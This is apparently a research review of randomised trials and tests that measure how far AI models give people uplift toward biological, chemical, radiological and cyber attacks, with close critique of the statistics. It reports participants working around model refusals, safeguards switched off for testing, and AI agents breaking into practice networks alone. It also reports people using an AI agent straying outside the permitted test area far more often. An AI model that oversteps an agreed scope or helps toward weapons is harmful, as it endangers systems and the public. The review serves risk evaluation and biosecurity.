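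Gupta and colleagues required improvement in both comparisons to gain confidence that an effect was real, but this rule can miss real effects. If AI helps with both tasks and each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, two independent comparisons will both detect it only 64% of the time. The comparisons in this trial were not fully independent, because both used the third group's first-day plans as a baseline. If that group happened to have a bad first day, AI would look more helpful in both comparisons.

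The rule could also miss a dangerous model that greatly improves new plans but doesn't help revise old ones. An attacker who uses AI from the start would get the full benefit of such a model's generative uplift. Gupta and colleagues argue that creating and revising "capture fundamentally different phenomena", and that measuring only one could mislead. But if the two are different, there's no reason to expect a dangerous model to help with both.

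Small effects would be hard to detect even in a single comparison. In the chemical domain, 45 people created plans with AI and 92 without. By the standard formula, groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If the Bonferroni correction covered 20 measures, the difference would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. At that size, the average person with AI would outscore roughly three quarters of the people without it. The radiological domain had the fewest participants and still produced a significant result, so AI's effect on new plans there was probably large.

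The requirement for a ten-point improvement can also miss important increases when success is unlikely. Technical experts gave AI-assisted biological plans a 7% chance of delivery, so AI could have added at most seven percentage points. If the plans made without AI had scored 2%, AI would have more than tripled the judged chance of delivery and still failed the test on this measure. That increase would matter a great deal for a weapon that could kill a very large number of people. Biological plans could have met the rule on other measures, such as accuracy, but none did.

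The biology finding therefore rules out a large, consistent improvement in novices' plans with this model, but not smaller changes. The radiological finding is stronger evidence of uplift, but radiological attacks are rare, so better plans would affect very few attempts unless AI also leads more people to try.

### The fix and the retest

Before releasing the model widely, Amazon responded to the radiological result by adding training examples aimed at the kinds of help that had improved the plans and updating the filters that screen questions and answers. Amazon's policy requires a retest after a company team adds safeguards, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they tested it again under the same framework. They give no scores for the retest and don't say how many people took part. A smaller trial would be more likely to find no significant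 difference, even if the model were as helpful as before.

In the Nova 2.0 Lite report, Krishna and colleagues conclude that the model stayed below the overall CBRN threshold despite the radiological uplift. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the later paper, in which radiological plans passed every criterion. Amazon's threshold refers to "a CBRN weapon", so one domain would seem to be enough to cross it. Neither paper explains how the results from the four domains combine into an overall conclusion.

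Krishna and colleagues also credit Amazon's existing safety systems for the low results in the other three domains, which suggests that the model had some safeguards during the trial. If so, the trial measured how much novices gained from a model that sometimes refused to help, and the same model without safeguards might have helped them more. Gupta and colleagues don't report how often it refused.

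This distinction matters especially for open-weight models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that these models largely lack the safeguards a company can apply while running a model for its users. A filter on Amazon's servers can't screen questions to a copy that someone has downloaded. Amazon (2026) released a new open-weight model, Ergo, on December 1, 2026. For a model like that, the only part of the radiological fix that would be possible is the change to the model's training.

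### How far the results extend

The experts could only predict whether the plans would work. A plan that looks sound may fail when a novice tries to handle the materials. The plans may also look worse than a real attacker's, since participants had hours while an attacker might have months. Gupta and colleagues asked graders to allow for the time pressure, but participants had no chance to learn from failed attempts or return to the model with new problems.

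Because the organisers assigned each person a weapon, the trial provides no evidence on displacement.

The trial tested one model before its release, which the paper does not name. If it was Nova 2.0 Lite, the trial took place no later than January 2026, and companies have since released much more capable models. Gupta and colleagues expect their scoring rules and thresholds to need adjusting as models and public tools improve. They all worked for Amazon or Nemesys at the time, and no outside group has repeated the trial.

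Cyberattacks and ordinary explosives were not part of the trial. Amazon has a separate threshold for cyberattacks, but its framework has none for explosives.

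## Biology trials in the laboratory and at the computer

The early trials of AI and biological weapons tested only planning. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had small teams plan an imaginary attack. Some teams had the internet and one of two 2023 chatbots, and others had only the internet. The chatbots made no significant difference to how experts rated the plans. Teams with one chatbot scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly higher. The researchers thought that differences in the teams' skills and approach probably mattered much more than the AI.

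OpenAI's trial, reported in *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation* (2024), involved 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI's participants used a research version with fewer safeguards, while RAND's teams used public versions and complained about refusals, which may have hidden some of what the models could do.

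The models improved quickly after that. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an essay by Luca Righetti for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Righetti, whose GovAI report modelled deliberate epidemics, then helped the research group Active Site test whether such a model would help a beginner do the laboratory work.

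### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory between June and August 2025.

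The AI group could use all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that companies normally put on dangerous biology questions. The organisers blocked every AI tool they knew of for the internet group, including the AI summaries in search results. Only four of the 76 later reported using AI, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. Staff taught everyone safety but gave no technical instruction. Participants had to work out for themselves which materials to request and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

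The trial's five tasks used harmless substitutes and together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was success at the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Hong and colleagues registered this outcome before the trial began, so they could not switch to a more favourable one afterwards. They did lower the pass mark for producing a virus after the trial, but before they knew who was in which group.

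| Task | With AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 0.329 |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.752 |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four (P = 0.759).

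The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, which the AI group also achieved about six days sooner on average and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI and 62.5% of those without succeeded at this task, a significant difference (P = 0.025). That comparison is less reliable because leaving out people who missed sessions can undo the balance that random assignment created between the groups. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without requiring stronger evidence for each, and they used one-sided tests, which check only for a benefit and so make it easier to find one.

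The researchers also divided the four later tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a person who never starts a task fails every step of it, so a few extra people starting could put one group ahead throughout. Still, the result is consistent with AI helping novices to start and get further, without helping many more of them to finish.

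### What nine successes can show

The trial had only nine successes in total, so chance differences in how one or two people did could change the result, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate, at 7.8% compared with 6.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or multiplying them by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

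The trial is much more informative about large effects. Its organisers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. In a companion study, experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, a gain of 15 percentage points. In the trial, the success rate was 1.4 points lower with AI, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. This is strong evidence against the gain that most of the experts and forecasters expected, at least for novices like these with mid-2025 models. Righetti reports in the METR essay that several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat because of the result.

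After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts with mild assumptions and updates them with the data. The model uses results from all the tasks to inform the estimate for each one, and accounts for differences in ability between participants. It estimates that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

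This is the best single estimate of execution uplift in biology so far, and it is compatible with no uplift. It also describes only one task. For the core sequence of tasks, the same statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Three independent tasks that each became 1.42 times as likely to succeed would give a ratio of nearly 2.9, but the tasks weren't independent, and AI didn't seem to help equally with all of them.

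Neither group's success rate is a good estimate of how often a real attacker would succeed. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, presented the work as separate exercises and simplified some of it. Participants didn't have to hide their work, but they couldn't study at home or ask anyone for advice, and they had to stop after eight weeks. Both groups worked under these conditions, so the conditions affect the measured uplift only if they made AI more or less useful. For example, AI might have helped participants find suppliers, which this trial didn't test.

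A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, agrees with the more favourable task results but adds very little evidence. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a harmless three-day task with bacteria. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people in the AI group and one in the internet group completed the task. With four successes among ten people, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the AI group's favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had succeeded. The paper gives the internet group's total as three, but it describes only one extra success, which would make two. Experts also helped people who got stuck,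 which probably made the groups' results more alike.

The Los Alamos team learned more from watching participants. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told people to press a red button that the equipment did not have. The o1 model did not seem to have this problem, but its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that studies like theirs should focus on how AI helps or hinders people, because laboratory trials will rarely be large enough for firm statistical conclusions. Active Site's trial partly supports this, since even 153 people were too few to measure a small effect on the hardest outcome.

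### Similar models at a desk

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a very different result with much the same generation of models. It tested novices on written and computer-based tasks from eight benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or problems. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience were each assigned either AI or no AI, and most did a single coding or problem-solving task. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

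Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to a little over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer. The improvement is large and statistically significant, though the written tests depend on only ten people, and some participants had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts for them.

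On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts using the internet scored 22%. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 41% with AI and 10% without it, and experts scored 31%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that both groups took. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues, so they could probably do better in their own laboratories.

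The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices using AI scored 25%. The novices must have been asking poor questions, rejecting correct answers or choosing badly between models that disagreed. Those who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher. Novices clearly beat the models on only one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, and a few participants had found its questions posted in full online. The organisers stopped collecting data on that test early, but access to the questions may still explain part of the novices' lead.

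AI also did not help people with one of the longer virology problems. Those without AI scored 58% and those with it 53%, a difference that chance could easily explain. For this problem, the organisers gave everyone the scientific paper that explained the underlying method. An omitted instruction and some refusals by the models make the result less reliable, but it suggests that much of the benefit elsewhere came from finding the right information, and that an attacker who already had the right source would gain less.

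Zhang and colleagues write in the study's summary that 89.6% of participants with AI "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information despite safeguards. In their fuller account, they write that these participants gave no indication of difficulty. The 89.6% may therefore include people who met a refusal but did not think it worth writing down.

### Why the results differ

Part of the gap arises because the studies report their results differently. In the laboratory, AI raised success at growing cells by 13.6 percentage points, slightly more than the 12-point gain on the computer. But 55% of people already succeeded at growing cells without AI, so that rate could not have tripled. This doesn't explain the results on the harder laboratory tasks, where the internet group's success rates were also low, leaving plenty of room for improvement.

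In a test question, an expert has also already noticed the problem and described it in the right technical terms, with the relevant details. A novice looking at a dish of dying cells may not realise that anything is wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts get more out of AI because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. A novice in a laboratory also has to carry out the answer, which a written test doesn't require.

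The web was also more useful in the laboratory than in the written tests. Both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading a description, and the internet group could watch the same videos as the AI group.

Some participants may have used AI badly. Everyone had four hours of training in it, and the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of that group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. People who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. The extra help may have been of little value, but people who are struggling probably ask more questions, which would hide a real benefit. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would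 have helped.

### When the advice was wrong

A more specific explanation appeared in November 2026, after SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, worked with RAND to re-examine the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, concentrated on DNA assembly, which begins with a design step done on a computer. They expected AI to be especially useful for that step.

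Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got far enough to request materials, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of those 60 used a design in their last attempt that could have worked. The other 31 would have failed however skilled they were with their hands. The original analysis made it look as if most people failed for lack of manual skill, because 56 of the 60 had asked for the right materials and only 12 of those 56 (21%) completed the task. But many of the 56 had asked for several options at once, only some of them correct.

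On this count, as many as 41% of the people with a workable design (12 of 29) completed the hands-on part. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper estimate, because people with wrong designs might also have made practical mistakes. People who chose a good design may also have been more careful or capable. If a better model had given all 60 a workable design and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task, or roughly a third of the AI group. In the internet group, 18% completed it.

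The transcripts show that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, although the 31 failed designs don't directly measure how often, since a person can ignore or misunderstand good advice. Hong and colleagues had noticed this too. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but were no quicker to request the correct ones. AI may have saved people some searching and then delayed them with wrong advice.

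Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the 2025 models made. The older models were also much less reliable when a question was badly written, as a novice's questions often are. These findings are a good reason to expect more uplift from current models, but nobody has yet measured it by following the newer answers in a laboratory. Progress may be uneven. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's newest flagship model as highly capable in biology, but with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up.

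Laboratory trials have trouble keeping up with this pace. Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, which Righetti considers comparable to the cost of developing a leading biology benchmark. In the METR essay, Righetti proposes running such trials about every six months and using benchmarks to test the models released in between.

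### How much of a barrier is tacit knowledge?

The reanalysis has revived an older argument about tacit knowledge. Written advice from better models will help novices if they fail because the current advice is wrong, but it won't help much if they fail mainly because they lack tacit knowledge.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and create a false sense of security. They think language can convey most of what a technical project needs. They questioned three models from 2024 about producing a known virus, judged the guidance accurate, and concluded that models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. But they assessed the answers themselves, and no novice tried to follow the guidance. Active Site's trial,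 with newer models and real novices, was a harder test of the same idea, and AI did not noticeably improve the trial's main outcome.

Writing for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue more narrowly in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term covers skills that differ widely in difficulty. By their estimate, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They accept that such expert judgement is a real barrier, but doubt that every dangerous outcome requires it. As evidence that ordinary laboratory skill is common, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science that US institutions awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter an international engineering biology competition each year.

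Most of those students have teachers and working laboratories, so they show how fast people learn with help. Active Site's internet group is better evidence about learning alone, and its results give both sides some support. More than half of its members learned within eight weeks to grow cells, a skill people traditionally learn from a mentor, but fewer than one in fifteen completed the three core tasks.

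Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, defends the traditional view in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, arguing that tacit knowledge exists in teams and organisations as well as in individuals, so no single person can have all of it. The main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. A factory in Kazakhstan received detailed instructions and samples from the institute that designed the weapon, but still needed five years to produce it. Scientists from the institute had to come and work beside the factory's staff, and adapting the process to local conditions then took another three years. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that novices cannot tell when AI advice is wrong, and the failed designs in Active Site's trial fit that description well.

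The Soviet case illustrates well how much written instructions leave out, but it is less useful for estimating what a small group could do, because the factory was trying to meet a military programme's needs. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's stronger point may be that a weapon requires many different stages to work together, and that most assessments look only at the first. None of the trials so far has tested the stages together, and even Active Site presented its tasks as separate exercises.

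Olvera's essay *Tacit Knowledge*, written for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, argues that delicate procedures require muscle memory and trained senses, which people acquire from hands-on mentors. But YouTube was popular with the trial's participants, and video seems to pass on some of what a mentor would show. It can't correct a beginner's technique. AI systems that can follow live video might eventually do so, though the red-button episode at Los Alamos suggests that early versions were not ready.

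How high the barrier is and how much AI lowers it are separate questions, though people on both sides sometimes treat the whole dispute as one about AI. One of Brent and McKelvey's main examples is a Norwegian extremist who taught himself the chemistry for a bomb before chatbots existed. His case suggests that a determined amateur can learn a lot from written instructions, which lowers the barrier for everyone and leaves less for AI to add. Similarly, if basic laboratory skill really takes only weeks to learn, many people could acquire it without a chatbot. AI would then matter mainly for the knowledge and judgement they still lacked, which is where the models have been improving fastest.

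### Novices or trained people?

All the laboratory results so far concern novices. One objection is that trained people are the greater danger, because they may need help with only one or two problems, whereas a novice needs help with everything. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, notes that how much AI helps may depend on what the user already knows, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use it to fill gaps in their knowledge.

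Planning studies give some support to the idea that AI helps trained people more than novices. In OpenAI's trial with GPT-4, the biologists' accuracy improved more than the students', although neither improvement was significant. Anthropic reported in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that biologists with doctorates scored 64% on written protocols with AI and 37% with only the internet. That difference was significant, but no plan was fully viable. Amazon's trial excluded trained people, so it can't show whether they benefit more.

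The main reply is that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill on a huge scale if they could. A country of 300 million would then have 300 such people, while a group of 200,000 biologists with doctorates would have 0.2 on average. For the biologists to pose as much risk as everyone else, each would-be attacker among them would need to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed.

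A ratio of 1,500 is quite possible, though. Only about 6% of Active Site's participants completed the core tasks. They worked in an equipped laboratory with harmless substitutes, and a real attack would demand much more. The calculation also assumes biologists are no more likely than anyone else to attempt an attack, whereas Righetti's epidemic model assumes they are more likely to.

Another reason to study trained people is that they can probably use a model's new abilities before novices can. A company that waits for novices to succeed in a laboratory may therefore get its warning late. Novice trials are still worth running because they would show when the number of capable people starts to grow quickly.

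The two best-known cases of biological terrorism by trained people differ in how much AI might have helped. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the chemical attack in Tokyo, had people with graduate degrees in its biological programme, but its biological attacks failed. AI might have helped the cult solve some of its technical problems, although Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the secrecy and organisation of covert programmes are obstacles too. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation concluded that a senior government biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Someone like that already has the skills and the laboratory, and would gain little from a chatbot. The people with the most to gain may be those with a degree in biology or a related subject but no experience of the particular work.

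No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of skilled people. They are harder to recruit than students, and their experience varies so much that two randomly chosen groups may not be alike unless they are large. One solution is to have each person do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without it, in random order, and compare that person's two results. Success is also hard to define, because skilled people might use AI to attempt something new, with no established result to check against. Righetti argues in the METR essay that researchers should start piloting expert trials now, since the methods will take several attempts to get right.

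## A randomised trial of AI help in cyberattacks

Researchers can test cyberattacks more directly than biological ones, because volunteers can break into a practice network without hurting anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) published the results in May as *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*.

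The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 people, about half of whom had access to AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants with AI used the models as chatbots and did the hacking themselves. Participants had eight hours for "capture the flag" challenges, in which people prove they have broken in by recovering a hidden piece of text. Recovered text is much easier to score than a written plan. Three of the challenges were complete attack chains, each made up of a series of questions.

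RAND sorted the participants into skill tiers and mainly compared novices with technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Almost nobody in either tier completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Neither the speed estimates nor most of the completion estimates were statistically significant.

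Half of the people with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. Unlike the novices in Active Site's laboratory study, RAND's participants had to work around refusals, so RAND's trial may understate what they could have done with an unfiltered model.

### What "not significant" means with 157 people

A difference is not significant when chance could fairly easily have produced one that large even if AI had no effect. AI may still have had an effect. Suppose that half of RAND's participants were novices, with 39 in each group, and that eight of the 39 without AI and 15 of the 39 with it completed the easiest chain. The gain would be 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points worse to 38 points better. A trial of that size would detect a real 18-point gain less than half the time.

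Pooling the tiers helps only a little. If 20% of people succeed without AI, a trial with 78 people in each group has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%, so it can reliably detect only a doubling or more. RAND's trial was large for its field. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had worked on human uplift studies, and the median study the interviewees discussed had 110 participants.

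The harder chains are more informative, even though almost everyone failed them. If none of 78 people with AI completed a chain, for example, the true success rate for similar people would probably be below 4%. These failures are good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not turn beginners into capable hackers in a day. They are less informative about smaller gains, because someone who gets stuck at the last step fails the chain, just like someone who gets stuck at the first.

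### Why finishing times mislead

The speed figures leave out everyone who failed. Suppose ten novices work without AI and two finish, after four and six hours. With AI, the same two would finish in two and three hours, and another two who would otherwise have failed would finish in seven and eight. The average time among finishers is five hours in both cases, even though AI halved the time for two people and enabled two more to succeed.

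The bias can also exaggerate how much time AI saves. If bad advice makes slower people in the AI group give up, only the quick ones finish. A fairer measure is the share of all participants who have finished by each hour, because it includes the people who fail.

### Getting started and getting to the end

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which is a boost across all the tasks. Both kinds concern carrying out tasks rather than planning, because every task in the trial was practical. The laboratory novices in Active Site's trial also seemed to get further with AI without finishing more often.

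Onboarding uplift may add few successful attacks at first, but it could matter more by increasing the number of attempts. Early progress may keep someone trying for weeks who would otherwise have lost interest within an hour. RAND advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers, though an eight-hour trial is too short to show whether people would persist.

The smaller gains on later questions may be partly due to differences in who reached them. If participants had to answer the early questions first, AI would have helped some weaker participants reach later questions that only stronger participants reached without it. Comparing the two groups on those questions would then understate how much AI helped.

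Novices gained 13 points more from AI than technical participants did, which fits a pattern called skill levelling, where AI helps weaker performers more than stronger ones. The trial is only weak evidence for this pattern. The 13-point difference is less certain than either group's gain because it combines the errors in both. Technical participants may also have had less room to improve on the easiest chain.

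A competition run by the company Hack The Box shows a similar pattern. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 120 teams using AI agents competed against 958 human-only teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times as high overall but only 1.69 times as high among the top 5%, and the best human team beat the best AI team. Teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so those with AI may have been keener or better prepared to begin with.

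How much a novice gains also seems to depend on their experience with AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 people through a 24-hour university competition in which all of them could use an AI assistant. Among people with little hacking knowledge, 91% of those experienced with AI completed several challenges, while 85% of those also new to AI completed one or none. People with little AI experience made up about half the sample but received 91% of the AI's refusals. The groups were small and people rated their own experience, but "novice" could cover two quite different kinds of attacker, those who are experienced with AI and those who are not.

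### A smaller trial with an AI agent

In November 2026, a controlled trial in China found a much larger effect. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied penetration testing, in which people break into a system with its owner's permission and report the weaknesses. The researchers matched 40 people into 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent. Everyone had eight hours on an identical practice network. The researchers also ran the agent alone.

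| | People with the agent | People without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 2,500 trials. The effect was large enough for Yu and colleagues to detect it clearly with a quarter as many participants as RAND used. However, the highest score, 158, went to someone working without AI.

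Several differences between the trials could explain the gap. Yu and colleagues' participants had an agent instead of a chatbot, a newer model and a setup that the researchers chose partly because it seldom refused. Their scoring also gave credit for partial progress, while RAND's main result counted only completed chains. All 40 participants got into the outer part of the network, which suggests that few were complete beginners. Their trial therefore provides better evidence about people with some experience than about novices.

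People with AI also strayed outside the permitted area 505 times, compared with eight times for those without it. Four people accounted for 87% of the 505. Straying is a serious problem for professional testers, who may damage systems that the client never agreed to include. Criminals have no such limits, although careless activity can reveal an intruder.

### When AI does the hacking

Four weeks after publishing its trial, RAND published a retest of the same challenges using AI agents built on two publicly available Anthropic models. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the agents solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The person in charge gave simple instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge, and stepped in only when a process stalled. In one case, a model started from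 progress that a different model had made. The challenges included some that nearly all of the human participants had failed, including the technical participants with AI.

A trial in which AI gives people advice measures how well they can ask questions, judge the answers and act on them. If an AI agent can do the whole task, an attacker can skip most of those steps. The trial's results may then badly understate the risk, because they include human mistakes that an agent working alone would not make.

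The retest used newer models and ran them as agents instead of chatbots. Tang and colleagues' competition comes closer to separating the effects of these two changes, because people and agents had access to the same models. The best agent came second overall, with about four hours of running time and less than $100 in computing costs, although agents had up to three attempts at each challenge. The people often held the AI back. They typically ran its suggested commands and reported the output within half a minute, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. Many added little judgement of their own and misdirected the AI with poorly explained requests.

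Yu and colleagues found the opposite on their network, where the agent got inside only when a person guided it. Human help may matter less with the newest models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two OpenAI models that, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into a well-protected simulated network without human help. Some real attackers are also relying less on human work, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), which lists agents carrying out several stages of an attack as an emerging trend.

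No novices took part in RAND's retest, so it does not measure uplift for novices. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install the agent could now solve the challenges, but some beginners might still struggle to set it up or notice when it has gone wrong. A trial suited to agents could measure how many practice networks a novice can break into in a week on a fixed budget, or how little someone needs to know to supervise an agent. The first measure would include the gain from running many attacks at once.

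The trial's models are also old for this field. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If that rate has held, the models of December 2026 can complete tasks about ten times as long as the models of August 2025 could. RAND estimated what 2025 chatbots added, so its results are a poor guide to what an attacker can gain from AI now.

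### How hacking trials differ from laboratory trials

A practice network can run the same software as a real company's, so breaking into it takes much the same work as a real attack, and researchers can test every step. Active Site's laboratory trial had to use harmless substitutes and separate exercises, and it stopped far short of a weapon. Hacking trials also take hours instead of weeks, and researchers can rerun the challenges cheaply when new AI agents appear, while a comparable update in biology would require another laboratory trial.

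The copy still leaves out defenders, because nobody in RAND's challenges watched for intruders or tried to stop them. Real defenders can also use AI. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a study of 58 people, found that working with AI led to fewer false alarms about phishing emails and fewer missed intrusions. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, but such tests would cost much more, and the results would depend on the defenders' skill.

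## Tests of models without a human attacker

Trials with people take so long that new models make their results outdated, as happened to RAND's hacking trial within weeks of publication. Researchers can test a model by itself much faster, often before the public can use it.

A test without a human attacker can show what information a model has, what it can do, and whether it will help someone who asks for something harmful, but not whether that person would then succeed. A model could have the relevant information but refuse to share it, or it could answer every question from someone who lacks the equipment to use the answers. In Amazon's trial, experts rated most of the chemical items as expert-level, although Gupta and colleagues confirmed no uplift in that domain.

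Testers can also leave a model's safeguards on to see what help an ordinary user would get, or turn them off to see the most the model could do. A high score with the safeguards off doesn't mean that the public version would give the same help.

The missing human matters least for cyberattacks, which an AI agent can carry out itself.

### Finding software flaws and exploiting them

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap both in finding software flaws and in writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. It gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It supported the claim about exploits but was much less sure about the claim about finding flaws.

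Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Some early comparisons had found the two models equal, partly because the testers used an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several tests.

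Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to look for flaws, and more searching would find more flaws even if the models were no better than before. Epoch AI could not separate the effect of the new model from that of the extra searching.

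The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Earlier tools had presumably found most of curl's flaws, so this result doesn't show how the model would do on neglected software. Epoch AI concluded that older models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious. Those advantages could still matter, because people would spend less time checking the results.

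### Whole attacks on practice networks

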